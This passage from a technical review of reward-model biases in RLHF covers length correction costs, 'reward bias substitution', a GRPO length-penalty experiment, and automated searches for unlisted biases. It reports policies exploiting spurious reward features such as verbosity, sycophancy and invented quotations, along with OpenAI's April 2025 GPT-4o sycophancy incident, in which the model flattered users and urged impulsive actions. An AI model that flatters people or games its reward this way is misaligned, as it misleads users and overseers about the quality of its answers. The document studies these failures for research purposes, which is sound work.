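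Balancing within length bins can lose more. If bin i holds a share wᵢ of the pairs, and the longer answer wins a share pᵢ of them, the share kept is

2 × Σ wᵢ × min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

Suppose two bins are the same size, and the longer answer wins 75% of the pairs in one and 45% in the other. It wins 60% overall, but balancing each bin keeps only 70% of the labels, because the longer answer wins too often in one bin and too rarely in the other, so both lose pairs. Small bins also lose labels by chance. Even if annotators have no preference for either length, a bin with ten pairs loses about a quarter of them on average, because an exact five-to-five split is uncommon. A bin with 1,000 pairs loses about 2.5%.

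Reweighting wastes much less data than discarding some of the longer answer's wins. A team can keep all of those wins and multiply their loss by (1 − p)/p. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted data are worth 4p(1 − p) of the original labels, which is 96% at p = 0.60 and 93% at p = 0.631. Reweighting has the same risk of overcorrection as discarding, because both subtract the same amount from the log-odds.

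The 7 to 9 points of accuracy that Singhal and colleagues lost by balancing are a separate cost.

### How many comparisons a measurement takes

To find out how much people like length itself, a team can show them pairs with equal content and count how often the longer answer wins. If the true share is near one half, the number of comparisons needed for a margin of error e at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / e².

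At the Prolific rate of $1 per comparison, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 385 comparisons ($385), and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400 ($2,400). Near an even split, 5 points is about 0.2 in log-odds, so if the answers differ by 200 tokens, 385 comparisons are enough to estimate b to within about 0.1 per hundred tokens.

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but judgements by the same person are not independent. If each person makes m judgements, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of comparisons is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The twelve lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study each judged 25 length-reversed pairs, for a total of 300 judgements. If ρ were 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, those 300 judgements would be equivalent to only about 88 independent ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues limited each participant to three judgements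 per study, which largely avoids this problem.

Confirming that a correction worked can cost more than making it. Training on Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs for length lowered the reward models' disagreement with people by 3.4 points, but with 100 test pairs the margin of error was about 14 points. By their method, reducing the margin to 3.4 points would take about 1,660 test pairs, which would cost nearly $5,000 at three judgements each. A paired analysis might need fewer, because their method treats the results before and after training as unrelated even though both come from the same test pairs.

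A team can at least reuse these judgements to test any number of reward models, because people's choices between two fixed answers don't depend on the model being tested.

### Varying five features at once

A crossed design for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, each either present or absent, has 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Its advantage is that one comparison can provide evidence about several features. Two versions chosen at random differ in length about half the time, so 770 comparisons include about 385 in which length differs, and the same is true of the other four features. Separate studies would need 5 × 385 = 1,925 comparisons. (The saving is somewhat smaller in practice, because differences in the other features add noise.)

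The drawback is the number of versions, since 32 combinations for each of 200 prompts make 6,400 texts. A fractional design uses only some of the combinations, chosen so that every feature is still present in half of the versions.

For a half fraction, a team codes each of the five features as +1 if present and −1 if absent. It varies four features freely and sets the fifth to the product of their values, which leaves 16 of the 32 combinations, or 3,200 texts. The effect of each feature then can't be separated from a joint effect of the other four, but that joint effect is usually small enough to ignore.

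A quarter fraction needs only 8 combinations, or 1,600 texts, but it can separate fewer effects. The team varies length, lists and jargon freely, sets flattery to length × lists, and sets vagueness to length × jargon. Flattery is then present whenever an answer is long with lists or short without them. If people like lists in long answers and dislike them in short ones, they will appear to like flattery.

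At an assumed price of two cents per rewrite, going from 32 combinations to 8 saves only $96. If a person checks every text at $1.00, the same reduction saves $4,800. Fractional designs are therefore mainly useful when people write or check the versions. Asking a language model for five changes at once also gives it more chances to alter the content, so people should probably check these texts.

### One budget, four routes

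Suppose a team wants to correct a length bias in one 8-billion-parameter reward model and needs 1,000 training pairs for the approaches that use new data. This budget uses a published price of $1.00 per human judgement and assumed prices for language models and computing.

Rewriting an answer takes about 1,100 input tokens and up to 850 output tokens, assuming conversations and answers as long as those in HelpSteer3 and about four characters per token. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, this costs just under two cents. Judging a pair and writing an ordinary answer each cost about one cent.

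Training on 1,000 pairs is cheap, and the budget allows $3 for it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made three passes over their data using light retraining (LoRA), with at most 512 tokens per example. If each answer has 512 tokens, three passes over 1,000 pairs come to about 3 million tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training would take about 25 minutes on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second.

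LoRA saves money only if the pairs contain evidence about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs did, but Kim and colleagues used pairs of equal length, which contained no such evidence.

The four routes are as follows:

- **New human pairs.** A language model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the team selects two so that length and apparent quality vary separately. Three people judge each pair. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, 89 of 100 length pairs had a clear winner, so 1,000 usable pairs take 1,124 pairs and 3,372 judgements.
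- **Rewritten pairs with model labels.** A language model pads or trims answers from existing pairs, and another judges each new pair in both orders. If these checks reject 60%, as Park and colleagues' did, 1,000 pairs take 2,500 rewrites and 5,000 model judgements.
- **Rewritten pairs with human checks.** One person also checks each pair that passes, and a check costs as much as a comparison. If people reject 9%, the share that Kaushik and colleagues discarded, the team has to check 1,099 pairs.
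- **Post-hoc correction.** The team makes 500 rewrites and uses them to find a verbosity direction in the model's activations, as Fein and colleagues did.

| Route | Human judgements | Model calls | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human pairs | $3,372 | $90 | $3 | $3,465 |
| Rewritten pairs, model labels | none | $100 | $3 | $103 |
| Rewritten pairs, human checks | $1,099 | $110 | $3 | $1,212 |
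| Post-hoc correction | none | $10 | under $1 | about $11 |

Measuring how much people like length, instead of assuming that b should be zero, adds about $400 to each approach for 385 human comparisons. With that included, the post-hoc correction costs about $410 and the rewritten pairs with model labels cost about $500, a difference smaller than the cost of a day of an engineer's time.

The ranking does not depend much on the assumed prices. If language models cost ten times as much, rewritten pairs with model labels would cost about $1,000, still less than a third of the price of new human pairs. The price of human judgements matters more. If judging the answers requires specialists who earn $60 an hour and take four minutes per comparison, the judgements for new human pairs would cost about $13,500.

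Human annotation is also slow. Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their procedure on a single round, partly because long waits for annotation made repeating the whole process impractical.

### When new data pay for themselves

One dataset can be used to train many reward models, while a post-hoc correction usually needs new tuning for each. If that tuning takes $300 more of an engineer's time than adding existing pairs to the training data, human-checked rewrites, at about $1,200, pay for themselves after about four reward models, and new human pairs after about twelve. The $300 is only a guess, and a team that automates its tuning might never recover the cost of the data.

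Reuse on this scale is common. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on their 26 million pairs. The four open reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were all trained on one earlier collection of 80,000 pairs, which Liu and colleagues used as their seed set. Of the 20 best reward models on RewardBench at the time, 16 were built on the same base model or trained on very similar data. Correcting a bias in such a collection could improve many later models without extra work for the teams that train them. Teams can also use the data to train a policy directly with DPO.

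Preference data goes out of date. Wang and colleagues note that early public collections contain answers from models that are weak by later standards. Pairs that train a reward model to ignore older models' filler may be less useful once newer models pad their answers differently.

New data can also be worth buying for a single reward model if no simple correction works. Fein and colleagues' method was unreliable for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Pairs in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong can help distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement, but someone has to know when the user is right. This costs almost nothing to check for questions with an answer key, but other questions may require experts, as vagueness did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

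## Has the bias gone, or has it moved?

Shorter answers alone don't prove that a correction for length bias has worked, because a policy can stop padding its answers and still become worse in some way that nobody measured.

Lamparth and colleagues call one version of this problem reward bias substitution. Reward models often give credit for several features that correlate with quality, such as length, a confident tone and agreement with the user. These features also correlate with one another, so removing one from the reward can change how much of the others the policy produces. For example, a policy under a length penalty can save words by leaving out hedges, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models score hedged answers lower anyway.

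### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies that start from the same model, one optimised for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. They compare the true quality of the policies' answers and the average level of every spurious feature except the one the correction targeted.

| Quality of answers | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
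|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Any change in another spurious feature counts, even a welcome one. A correction for length that made the policy less flattering and left quality the same would still be classed as substitution. The change in length itself doesn't count, so a correction that halved the length of every answer and changed nothing else would be classed as "no effect", even though many readers would prefer the shorter answers.

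The outcome can also depend on which answers developers use to fit the correction. In one simulation, the reward for length followed a curve, and fitting the correction to shorter answers changed the estimated weight on length from 1.0 to −1.4. Correcting with one estimate led to substitution, and correcting with the other led to success with side effects.

### How removing one bias can expose another

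A small example with two correlated features shows the mechanism. Measure length and confidence in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and suppose their correlation in its answers is −0.5, because long answers hedge more. The reward is 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and β is 1. If both features follow a normal distribution, the best policy shifts the average of each feature by

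its own weight + correlation × the other feature's weight.

| Weight on length | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original reward) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 (length removed) | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 (penalty too strong) | −1.25 | 1.0 |

Removing length from the reward raises average confidence by half a standard deviation, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. In this example, though, the reward already favoured confidence, but the reward for length cancelled the effect. Penalising length too heavily raises confidence further, because the penalty favours short answers, which tend to be confident.

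With a correlation of +0.5, removing length would lower average confidence instead. Real features can be correlated positively or negatively. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for differences between models and posts, so a length penalty might encourage flattery. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), who found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased both.

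### Why a fixed test set can miss the change

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on answers collected in advance. The policy will write different answers, in which length and confidence may be related differently. If the two features are uncorrelated in the test set, the test will show that the weight on length has fallen from 1 to 0 and the weight on confidence is still 0.5. This looks like a success, but the test contains no information about the starting model's answers, which determine what happens to confidence.

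Lamparth and colleagues turn this into an impossibility proof by adding a third feature, content, which alone determines true quality. The reward is length + confidence + content, and the correction removes length. They keep the test set, the reward model and the correction the same, and vary only the starting model. The table adapts their construction, again with β = 1. (They use a positive correlation between length and the second spurious feature, which reverses the sign of its change.)

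| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with content | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any score computed from the test set is identical in all four rows, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer. Adding harder pairs or more features to the test set doesn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model.

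The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues' current abstract says the different outcomes "can produce" identical test results, which is more accurate than the "produce" in an earlier version. The proof also needs a test set that differs from the starting model's answers. If the test answers come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by e^(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely wrote.

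A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test only partly predicts how well the resulting policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO.

Accuracy tests also ignore the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every difference between scores, the same answers win and accuracy doesn't change. But the policy will train as if β had doubled, so it will stay closer to the starting model.

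Conversely, measuring quality and every spurious feature in both policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because those quantities define the outcomes. The proof assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that any feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption resembles the one behind counterfactual pairs and sometimes fails for similar reasons. For instance, a three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks. In practice, measuring true quality and knowing which features are spurious are harder than meeting these assumptions.

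### A length penalty during training

To test whether substitution happens in a real model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the score from Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B reward model minus λ for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds at each of three values of λ.

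They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, and asked them to state the probability that each answer was right. To test sycophancy, they challenged the policies' answers and counted how often a policy abandoned a correct one.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
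| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC, confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the penalty at λ = 8, the policy became less accurate on trivia questions while stating slightly more confidence. The penalty is the likely cause, because training without it left accuracy and confidence about where they started. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU didn't fall, which suggests that the policy hadn't simply lost knowledge. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

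This result is worrying, but "the bias moved to confidence" describes only a small part of it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy, which the rise in confidence doesn't explain.

The penalty may also have been too strong. Training without it had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 was enough to reverse that. At that strength, the fall in accuracy was small enough to be chance. The clear damage came at λ = 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalties in advance instead of fitting them to the reward model's measured length bias, so λ = 8 may correspond to the last row of the two-feature example, where the weight on length is negative. (Training capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some of the length bias.)

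The size of the damage is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling error from the 1,000 questions would account for only about 3 points on either side, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the four seeds.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they used one reward model, one starting model and one set of prompts, and that a single language model graded the trivia answers. They also didn't check whether confidence raised the reward model's scores for these policies' answers. They suggest regressing score on confidence within each prompt, controlling for length, which would directly test their explanation.

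In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar penalty to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals rather than overconfidence. They didn't compare the number of refusals with that of an unpenalised policy, so it isn't clear that the penalty caused the refusals.

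### Two published corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the fitted curve from Huang and colleagues and the correction to the activations from Fein and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best one before and after correction.

With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the fitted curve reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and the within-prompt correlations were less encouraging.

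| Reward model | Original | Fitted curve | Activation correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

With the fitted curve, all four newer models ended up with negative correlations. Three had been positive, and AllenAI's was already negative.

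An invented example shows how this can happen. One prompt has answers of 50 and 150 tokens, with scores of 1.0 and 1.1. Another has answers of 450 and 550 tokens, with scores of 3.0 and 3.1. Within each prompt, the answer that is 100 tokens longer scores 0.1 higher. A straight line fitted through all four answers rises by about 0.48 per 100 tokens, mainly because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that line leaves a penalty of about 0.38 per 100 tokens within each prompt, so the shorter answer now scores higher for both prompts.

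The effect on answer quality was small and mixed. After adjustment for length, answers chosen with the fitted curve won 48.2% to 51.2% of comparisons with the original choices. They did significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two others. On school mathematics, accuracy with AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used the curve's default strength, and tuning it might have helped.

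The activation correction brought every AlpacaEval correlation closer to zero. But Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent test.

These results are better evidence for the warning about test sets than for substitution. The fitted curve failed to remove the length bias within prompts, and nobody measured whether confidence or any other feature changed. A developer could have found this failure without training a policy by computing the correlation within prompts on existing answers.

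### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that met their standard of evidence for a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test above. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in policy quality.

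This standard is demanding, and a correction may have worked even if the evidence for it falls short. The 12 works that found better policies give a developer some reason to use their methods, even if a side effect went unnoticed. But no work in the survey measured the policy's confidence, so if length corrections often affect confidence, these experiments would not have shown it.

In Bu and colleagues' test of label balancing, one of the five cases of falling quality, the balanced policy lost to the ordinarily trained one more often than it won. That looks like overcorrection, but without measurements of other features, we can't rule out substitution.

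### Would better data avoid substitution?

The GRPO experiment applied a penalty to the finished score. It did not test balanced human comparisons or counterfactual pairs such as those of Kim and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether those methods cause as much substitution. The impossibility proof doesn't cover them either, because it is about a fixed correction to an existing reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold for methods that change the data and retrain, but they don't prove it.

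In the two-feature example, the policy depends only on the final reward. So if better data and a well-chosen penalty both set the weight on length to zero and leave the weight on confidence at 0.5, average confidence rises to the same level with either method. Better data would have an advantage only if it also lowered the weight on confidence or avoided the overcorrection that a badly chosen penalty can cause.

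New human comparisons won't necessarily lower that weight. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, so length-matched pairs may still teach a reward model to favour confidence. Counterfactual pairs could make this worse if the rewriter pads losing answers with hedges, because the reward model may then learn to penalise hedging as well as length. Pairs that vary length and confidence separately, on questions with known answers, would address both biases.

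A fair experiment would start with one biased reward model and correct it in several ways, including a fitted penalty, an activation correction, balanced human pairs and counterfactual pairs. The researchers would tune each correction until the resulting policies wrote answers of the same average length, then compare the policies' accuracy, confidence and sycophancy. If all the policies showed similar changes, shortening the answers would be the likely cause. If the policies trained using balanced or counterfactual pairs changed less, that would be a reason to pay for the data.

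If accuracy varied between seeds as much as it did at λ = 8, the experiment would need about 11 training runs per remedy for a 10-point difference in accuracy to reach two standard errors, and about 44 for a 5-point difference. Milder corrections might need fewer, because accuracy varied much less between seeds without a penalty.

### What to report

Best-of-N selection is a cheaper check because it doesn't require training a policy, but it only approximates what training would do. With either method, a developer who claims to have removed a length bias should report the following, most of which Lamparth and colleagues recommend:

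- The average length, stated confidence and sycophancy of the policy's answers under the original and corrected rewards, along with any other features that the correction might affect.
- The change in answer quality, using an answer key, human judges or a language-model judge with different criteria from the reward model's.
- The correlation between score and length within prompts, as well as across all prompts.
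- The standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers, before and after the correction.
- Results for at least two starting models from different families, and for corrections fitted to at least two sources of data, such as human and language-model labels.
- Results at partial strength if quality falls. If a weaker correction improves quality, the original one was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.
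- The variation between training seeds and the number of features tested. With ten independent features and a 5% threshold for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

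## Biases that nobody listed in advance

All the remedies so far, whether they change the data or the reward, start from a bias that someone has already identified. Removing such a bias takes four steps:

1. Name the bias.
2. Detect it in the reward model or the policy.
3. Vary it without changing anything else that matters.
4. Know which answer should win, or how much of the preference to remove.

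A failure at any of the four steps can leave the bias in place. If a team succeeded at each step for 80% of its reward model's biases, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four for about 41% of them.

Recent corrections still need a list of biases to target. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, edits the weights of a reward model's final layer to correct predefined attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The list of known biases keeps growing, and Fein and colleagues recently added answer order and the style of particular language models. Covering every combination of even five two-level features takes 32 versions of each answer. Correcting for one feature can also shift the policy towards another that nobody measured.

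### A failure at each step

Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B reward model, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, often scores an answer higher if there are three spaces between words instead of one, a bias that probably nobody had listed to check. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) report in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that they found it after Skywork had released the model. They found it by luck, when one of their sampled answers contained a typo and their search began trying variations on it. Typos and repeated words, unlike extra spaces, lowered the score.

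A known bias can also go undetected. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process tracked it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

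The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

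OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. These should help with future sycophantic models, but not with other biases that nobody has listed. Two other changes might help with those: an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback, and more weight for expert testers' impressions.

The third step can fail even when a search has found a real bias. Wang and colleagues asked about plausible events that had never happened, and found that Skywork's reward model favored answers with a short quotation from a named official. Adding such a quotation also means inventing a fact. When the researchers tested invented details in general, the reward rose by 2.5 on average, although a language-model judge preferred the answers with those details only 16% of the time. Teaching the reward model to ignore quotations might therefore have left its broader bias toward invented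 details in place.

The labels can also be wrong. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points after adjustment for length. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe material, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Balancing the pairs better would not help if the same voters labelled them.

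### Searching preference data

Movva and colleagues found the refusal problem without looking for it. Their method turns both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair.

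GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. To check the description, a smaller model uses it to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with its measured strength. They then fit

log-odds(A wins) = α + β × feature + γ × (length of A − length of B),

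where β shows how the feature relates to winning when the lengths are equal.

Across seven preference datasets, the features recovered about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. In 60% of pairs, they also matched at least one reason the annotators wrote down, though a random set of inactive features did so in 33%.

Many of the preferences differ between datasets. Reddit users like jokes and informal language, while annotators of Anthropic's dialogue data dislike them. Developers often combine these datasets, so a reward model may learn from contradictory labels.

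The refusal problem was fairly easy to reduce once it had been found. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly.

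Other findings are easy to misread. In a collection called Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain this, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so rewarding it to offset the "bias" would encourage irrelevant remarks. Ignoring the finding is also risky, because a reward model may score answers lower for mentioning sustainability even when a user asks about it.

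The search is also incomplete. On average, only about 20 of the 32 features had a description that passed the check. A larger autoencoder with 128 features found 72 distinct features in Community Alignment, compared with 24 for the standard size, although more of its features were redundant.

The method also doesn't use the prompt, so it can't reliably detect whether an answer agrees with something the user said. It excludes questions with objectively correct answers, and it can only find features that differ between the two answers in a pair. If a feature such as tone never differs within pairs, a reward model's scores may still depend on it, just as they may still depend on length after training on length-matched pairs.

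### Searching a trained reward model

Searching the reward model can find preferences that the labels don't explain. Wang and colleagues start with 20 topics, such as how-to guides and conspiracy theories, and have language models write questions on each. Several open models answer the questions, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then suggests features that seem more common in high-scoring answers.

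To test a suggestion, a language model rewrites answers to include the feature and to leave it out. A feature counts as a bias if

- the reward model gives the version with the feature a higher score on average, and
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, prefers that version less than half the time.

The search keeps the most promising features, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats the test. It then tests the remaining features again with rewrites from three different models, which makes it less likely that the result comes from the way one model rewrites text.

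This process left 17 candidate biases on seven of the 20 topics. On new questions, only ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" was one of those that failed. It raised the reward, but the evidence that the judge preferred answers without it was too weak.

Even some of the ten are debatable. One is a preference for short explanations of technical terms in answers about the model's consciousness, and another is for suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. The judge rated both unfavorably, but some readers would find them helpful. The researchers also checked by hand that people would find each feature undesirable, so the result still depends on someone's opinion of which label is right.

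A search for disagreements between a judge and a reward model will miss a bias that both share, such as a preference for padding. *BiasScope* (2026) searched automatically for biases in language models used as judges and found that Qwen3-8B favored elaborate answers even when the extra detail added no relevance or accuracy.

Wang and colleagues estimated how much the search misses by adding artificial biases to the scores, such as a bonus for bulleted lists. The first round of suggestions was most likely to identify the bias when many sampled answers had the affected feature and many did not. Later rounds can find rarer features, such as the triple spaces. But the search can easily miss a feature that is rare before training, and the policy may learn to produce that feature often if it earns a high reward.

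Searching a reward model's internal features has been less productive so far. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did not find all the features that affected the reward and expected little from the method as a way to discover biases. Wang and colleagues' first attempts with sparse autoencoders also worked less well than their search by rewriting.

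He and colleagues use human labels instead of a language-model judge. They sample 50 pairs for each reward model and keep a candidate bias only if the reward model's preference differed from the human label on the pair and rewrites in both directions confirm the effect. A sample of that size has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no example of a bias that misleads the reward model in 2% of pairs. The method also can't find biases that the annotators share, however large the sample, because the reward model's preferences then match the labels.

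### Pairing answers with other prompts

Some researchers try to remove unlisted biases without finding them first. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) divide the reasons for a preference into those that depend on how well an answer suits the prompt and those that depend only on the answers. They call the second kind artifacts, and include length, bold type and stock phrases among them.

Their method, robust reward model training (RRM), needs no new text and no new human labels. For each preference pair, they draw two other pairs at random from the collection. Suppose the first pair answers the question about boiling an egg, and the others answer questions about mortgages and vaccines. The six answers can form 15 pairs under the egg question:

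- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight set an egg answer against an answer about mortgages or vaccines. The egg answer wins.
- Six set two answers about mortgages or vaccines against each other. These are ties.

The eight relevance pairs balance every artifact at once, including those nobody has thought of. Over the whole collection, each answer wins four of these pairs, under its own prompt, and loses four, under other prompts, so no feature of an answer considered alone can predict the winner. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, it wins about 51% of all decided pairs once the relevance pairs are added.

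The ties provide evidence about b, the length coefficient, because they compare answers with equally useful content without anyone having to write such pairs. Neither an answer about mortgages nor one about vaccines helps with boiling an egg. If one is 100 tokens longer, the log-odds that it is preferred are b × 100, so the loss on a tie is lowest when b = 0.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so the researchers filter them with an ordinary reward model. They run it on a random half and keep the pairs where its prediction is off by at least 0.2. They keep a tie if the model gives one answer at least a 70% chance of winning, which means something other than relevance is influencing the score. The filter selects pairs that reveal a bias without anyone having to name it. This leaves about 1.7 million new pairs, in addition to 700,000 original ones.

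#### Results

The researchers trained an ordinary reward model and a robust one from Gemma 2 9B. The robust model was 84.2% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary model. It did better on hard chat questions (65.6% compared with 51.5%) and safety (83.9% compared with 78.5%), but worse on reasoning (90.6% compared with 94.6%). The next table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

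| Policy | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, ordinary reward model | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64, RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO, ordinary reward model | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO, ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| DPO, RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| DPO, RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |

The unadjusted win rates are the most convincing, because they rose even though the answers became much shorter. RRM also did better here than ODIN, which targets length explicitly. But ODIN scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, with 8.39 out of 10 against 8.31.

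Leaving out the ties made almost no difference, so the relevance pairs probably account for most of the effect. They resemble the random pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried, except that chosen answers can also be the preferred answer in a pair. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found RRM's pairing effective.

In another experiment, the researchers planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers before training. They then put the same phrase in front of some of a policy's answers and used best-of-N selection. The robust reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to pick answers with the phrase. This test favors the robust model, which is designed for biases that, like this one, don't depend on the prompt.

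#### What the method assumes

RRM assumes that a rejected answer is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is sometimes false. Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, and the rejected answer explains how. If a relevance pair compares that explanation with "I can't help with that", taken from a different conversation, RRM labels the explanation as preferred because it is on topic.

The method also treats every quality that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. Clear writing and correct arithmetic are good under almost any prompt, yet labeling a correct proof and a flawed one as tied answers to the unrelated egg question gives the model evidence that correctness doesn't matter. This might explain some of the lost accuracy on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve but not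 why it fell.

The researchers also offer a proof that training on the combined data removes the effect of artifacts, but it relies on the labels of the added pairs, and the original pairs still reflect whatever the annotators liked. Their reward model takes both answers as input together, so it could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and still favor longer answers when both are relevant, as a policy's answers usually are.

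### Naming what should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that prompts a language model to list the important qualities of a good answer, such as accuracy and relevance, rather than the biases to remove. There are fairly few such qualities, while the features that merely accompany them may be too numerous to list.

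The egg question shows how it works. Suppose the language model lists accuracy and completeness. Crome then creates three kinds of pair:

- A degraded pair. The language model changes a boiling time in the good answer to a wrong one. The original wins.
- An upgraded pair. The language model adds the times for soft and medium yolks to the poor answer, which makes it 40 tokens longer. The new version wins.
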